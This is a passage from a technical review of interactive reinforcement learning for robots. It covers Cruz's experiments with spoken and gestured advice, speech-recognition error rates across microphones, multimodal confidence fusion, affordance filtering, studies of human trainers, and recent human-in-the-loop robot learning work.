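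Reusing advice can also save the trainer's time. Liang and Cruz stored each piece of advice with a summary of the last 16 states, and applied it again when a similar sequence came up. For the four-legged robot, the new method reused advice about 120,000 times, while a method that required exactly the same state never reused any. The new method sped up early training, although part of the gain may have come from the summarising network, which had already learned from the trainer's own actions. Later in training, old advice that no longer fitted could lower the reward. The method was still sensitive to a drop in the trainer's accuracy from 100% to 90%, because it cannot check the advice it stores.

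*When and What to Teach* (2026) applies the idea of a teaching budget to AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The learner first attempts each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to call on a teacher model to attempt the same task from the beginning. If the teacher succeeds, its attempt and the learner's failed one become a pair of training examples for the learner. The goal is to raise the learner's success rate on unaided first attempts, so the teacher's skill cannot inflate the score as it could in Cruz's experiments. The method depends on failures having minor consequences, which makes it less suitable for a physical robot that might break a cup.

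## Simulations with recorded human speech and gestures

In the third kind of experiment, the robot had to recognise human speech or gestures before it could follow the advice. To control how often advice came, Cruz again used a program that could already perform the task as the trainer. The program chose when to give advice and which action to advise, then played a recording of a person giving that instruction. Cruz lists the lack of a live trainer as a limitation, since the system ran offline with "no dynamic human advice". With recordings, he could study how recognition errors affect learning, but not how people behave as trainers.

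### Spoken commands through five microphones

Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive reinforcement learning through speech guidance in a domestic scenario*, began with speech alone. They gave the robot's seven actions 33 different wordings, so that "get the sponge", "take the sponge" and "lift the sponge" all named the same action. Their recognizer, DOCKS, works in four steps:

1. Google Voice Search, an online service, turns the recording into text and returns its ten best guesses.
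2. DOCKS converts each guess into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.
3. It counts how many phonemes it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each guess into each of the 33 commands. This count is the Levenshtein distance.
4. It picks the command with the smallest distance.

Google had trained its service on far more speech than a local program could draw on, but the service was suited to web searches rather than orders to a robot. DOCKS corrects for this by comparing sounds instead of words, because a wrong transcription often still sounds like the right command. But it always returns one of the 33 commands, even when none matches well.

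The team recorded the commands with five microphones at once, first in their normal positions and then from a metre away.

| Microphone | Wrong commands, normal position | Wrong commands, 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | 0% | 3.03% |
| UB1 | 0% | 6.06% |
| Digital | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Headset | 3.03% | 12.12% |
| Pro1 (worn by a wooden head) | 27.27% | 30.30% |

All these figures are multiples of 1/33, so each probably comes from reading each command once. At one metre, the best microphone led to one error and the worst to ten.

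Cruz then compared three versions of a simulated Baxter robot: one without advice, one advised through the Snowflake and one through the Pro1, both at a metre. Each version had 100 runs of 100 episodes, with contextual affordances to block ruinous actions. The probability of feedback (L) was 0.2 and its consistency (C) was 0.9. To estimate how often useful advice reached the robot, Cruz multiplied these settings by the share of commands the recognizer got right:

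I = L × C × sentence accuracy

For the Snowflake this gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9697, or 17.45% of steps, and for the Pro1 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6970, or 12.55%. Both advised robots needed fewer actions than the unadvised one. The two differed slightly in the first ten episodes and hardly at all after that. Cruz concluded that even the lower rate was enough for the robot to benefit.

The formula treats a misheard command as if the trainer had said nothing, but the robot may carry out the wrong command. In the published algorithm, the trainer spoke at 18% of steps and never gave bad advice on purpose, because inconsistent advice was left out. With the Pro1, the robot therefore heard the right command at 12.55% of steps and a wrong one at about 5.5%, compared with about 0.5% for wrong commands with the Snowflake. Some of these errors were probably harmless, since mistaking "take the sponge" for "lift the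 sponge" changes nothing, but Cruz does not say how many.

About 70% of the commands the robot received through the Pro1 were correct. In the experiments with a trained agent as adviser, advice that was correct 75% of the time brought no significant benefit. Two differences probably explain why the poorer advice helped here. The affordance filter stopped the robot from carrying out commands that would have ruined the task. (As printed, the algorithm checks the robot's own choice a second time instead of the advised action, but every episode ended in success, so the program presumably checked the advice.) Recognition errors are also less harmful than the earlier trainer's bad advice, which was always the action it rated worst. If misheard commands were spread evenly over the six other actions, only one in six would ruin the task on the shortest route. Without the filter, misheard commands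 would then spoil about 13% of otherwise perfect attempts with the Pro1 and about 1% with the Snowflake.

The 2015 paper describes the system as robust against wrong instructions from the speech recognizer. The results support this for a robot that already knows which actions ruin the task. Cruz did not compare microphones using a robot that lacked this knowledge. He nevertheless concludes in his dissertation that a poor microphone may lead to worse learning, which is plausible but was not the result of this experiment.

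### Combining speech and gestures

A second input channel could catch some of these errors. In *Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Cruz, Parisi and colleagues (2016) added a depth camera to capture gestures, with one gesture for each of the seven actions. They recorded a trainer giving each instruction four times in speech and four times in gesture.

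Each channel now produced a confidence score as well as a command. For speech, the program divides the Levenshtein distance between the closest guess and the chosen command by the command's length, then subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. If the closest guess differs from a ten-phoneme command by one phoneme, the score is 0.9. For gestures, a neural network makes a prediction every three video frames, and the program takes the most common of the last five. If three of the five agree, the score is 0.6.

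The program combines the two by taking the command with the higher score and computing a joint confidence:

joint confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

Here φ is the sum of the two scores if the channels agree and the difference between them if they conflict. Dividing by ln 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the result is ln 2.5 / ln 3, or about 0.83, if the channels agree, and ln 1.3 / ln 3, or about 0.24, if they conflict.

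The robot follows the advice only if the joint confidence exceeds a threshold. Cruz and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, of which 0.25 generally worked best. In the example, the joint confidence would exceed 0.25 if the channels agreed and fall just short of it if they conflicted. With this threshold, the robot follows conflicting advice only when the two scores differ by more than about 0.32.

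Agreement between two independent channels should make a command more credible, yet in the example it lowers the confidence from 0.9 for speech alone to 0.83. The joint confidence is therefore not the probability that the command is right. The drop does little harm at a threshold of 0.25, but a high threshold would reject some commands because a second channel had weakly confirmed them.

Cruz and colleagues compared the channels by training 100 learners for 500 episodes in each condition, with advice at 30% of steps and no contextual affordances. Learners advised by speech alone or gestures alone took more than 200 episodes to level off, at an average reward of about 0.3. Learners advised through both channels reached that reward in fewer than 200 episodes and levelled off at about 0.4. Since a success yields a reward of about 0.85 and a failure about −1, the extra 0.1 means roughly five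 more successes per 100 attempts.

It is not clear where this gain came from. The speech recognizer made one mistake on the test recordings, taking "get" for "go home" with a confidence of 0.5. The gesture network identified every gesture correctly, so the speech error was the only misread command that fusion could correct. The network sometimes reported a gesture when the trainer was between gestures, with confidences of 0.2 and 0.4. These false commands may have held back the learners that relied on gestures alone, but Cruz and colleagues don't report how often the robot received them. The experiment would have been a better test of fusion with clearer errors in both speech and gestures, noisy rooms and several speakers.

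### Advice that would ruin the task

A high confidence means that the robot has probably understood the trainer, but the trainer may still be wrong. In *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) therefore passed the combined command through the contextual affordance network. If the network predicted a failed state, the robot ignored the advice, however high the confidence. The same check applied to actions the robot chose itself.

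They also varied how often the check was available, to simulate incomplete knowledge of the task. They again used 100 learners, 500 episodes and advice at 30% of steps.

| Availability of affordances | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | Unadvised learners did about as well as advised learners without affordances |
| 50% | Unadvised learners did better than advised learners without affordances |
| 80% | Advised and unadvised learners both clearly beat those without affordances |
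| 100% | Both quickly reached their maximum reward, and advice made only a slight difference |

Using affordances at half of the steps to avoid actions that ruin the task thus helped the agent more than spoken and gestured advice at 30% of the steps. Much of the benefit of advice in this task evidently came from avoiding failure, which the affordances made possible without a trainer. Once the agent could no longer fail, advice could still shorten the early episodes but could add little to the final reward.

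Partial availability is a mild limitation because the network never blocks a useful action, although at 30% availability it gives no warning 70% of the time. Even at 80% availability, a learner that knew the shortest route would fail in about 4% of its attempts because of random exploration.

### How live people give advice

The simulated trainer spoke at random moments, always in time, and knew the right action. Cruz later helped test how closely people fit this description. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues asked 20 university students with no machine learning experience to train a program on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out.

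Ten students told the car which way to accelerate next, and it did so. The other ten judged its last action as right or wrong, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1 from it. Everyone first heard an explanation of the best strategy, and then had half a second at each step to press a key or do nothing. Students ended the session when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of advising it.

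Bignold and colleagues reused the results to build simulated trainers in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They report that students who recommended actions gave advice at 47.3% of steps and were right 94.9% of the time, while those who judged actions gave advice at 26.9% of steps and were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance.

The gap in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, even with ten people in each group. The difference in how often the groups gave advice is less certain (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, which is also the p-value of one of their own results, instead of the usual 0.05.

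The researchers suspect that delay caused most of the errors. A late "wrong" is applied to the car's next action, which may have been right, but a late "left" is usually still correct because the best direction stays the same for many steps. Consistent with this, students who named actions made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes.

The study supports Cruz's decision to have trainers name actions instead of giving rewards. The students who judged actions also favoured praise, which made up 66% of their judgements. But the 94.9% result may not carry over to cleaning a table. The students chose between two directions and knew the solution, while the cleaning robot has seven actions. The right action in the cleaning task also changes at every step of the shortest route. A command that came one step late would tell the robot to repeat its last action,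 and "clean" two steps late could arrive when the hand is at home, where cleaning ruins the task. A real robot's slower movements would at least give people more than half a second to respond.

The students also gave more advice in states that the car reached only once it was already driving well. Simulating feedback with a constant probability does not reproduce this pattern. The students' timing was the opposite of what a learner needs, since good advice helps most before the learner has found a solution.

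*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats when a person corrects a robot as information in itself. It draws on a study in which 120 people could push a robot arm off its course whenever they liked. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 episodes, or about one for every two. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following preset paths. The study can therefore show when people step in, but not how they would adapt to a robot that improves.

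### Live corrections on physical robots

Physical robots now learn by reinforcement learning while a person watches and intervenes. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an influential system of this kind. The robot starts from human demonstrations and practises on its own. When it goes wrong, the person's action replaces the robot's, as in Cruz's work. HIL-SERL outperformed a method that learned only by copying the same number of demonstrations and corrections. This supports Cruz's view that a robot should learn from reward as well as from advice.

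Cruz hoped that a trainer would rarely have to intervene, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL needs human intervention throughout training, which takes a lot of labour. People had to step in when the arm kept hovering around one spot, when wrong value estimates drove it away from the object, and when it was about to hit an obstacle or get stuck. These interventions depend on what the robot is doing, so their timing resembles mistake correcting more than the random advice in Cruz's recordings.

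Cruz's learner does not record the trainer's interventions, but *Res-HIL* (2026) uses their timing to change the reward and gives the robot the person's actions as examples to imitate. The robot learns more from each correction this way, but the method relies on the person being right. *GAINS* (2026) describes real interventions as "often delayed, inconsistent, or noisy" and says that earlier methods assume reliable ones. Cruz did test unreliable advice, but with a fixed error rate and no delay.

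Delay is hard to avoid with speech. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people changed a robot's movement by talking to it, and the robot responded 1.7 seconds after they finished speaking. A language model took 1.3 seconds to interpret the command, and planning the movement took 0.4 seconds. That is fast enough for a robot that pauses between steps such as "get" and "go left", but slow for stopping a robot's hand before it knocks over a cup.

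Other systems avoid the problem by collecting corrections after a failure. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), when the robot fails a task, a person explains what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top". The system stores the correction as a skill, and the experiment tests whether skills learned from placing a cup on a table reduce failures when the robot places a box on a shelf. *FlowCorrect* (2026) trains a physical arm on eight demonstrations per task, then uses ten human corrections for each kind of failure targeted for repair. Cruz's robot, by contrast, could receive hundreds of pieces of advice over 500 episodes.

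*ReDex* (2026) includes a test that the Hamburg experiments lacked. After a robot hand learns in simulation and a person corrects it on the physical machine, the researchers test it 25 times on each object without help.

Some studies still keep trainers away from the physical robot for safety. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections while watching a simulated arm, because some of the methods being compared made the real one move erratically. The simulated arm changed its behaviour after each correction, so participants could react to what it had learned. The researchers later used expert demonstrations and the recorded corrections to train a physical arm offline.
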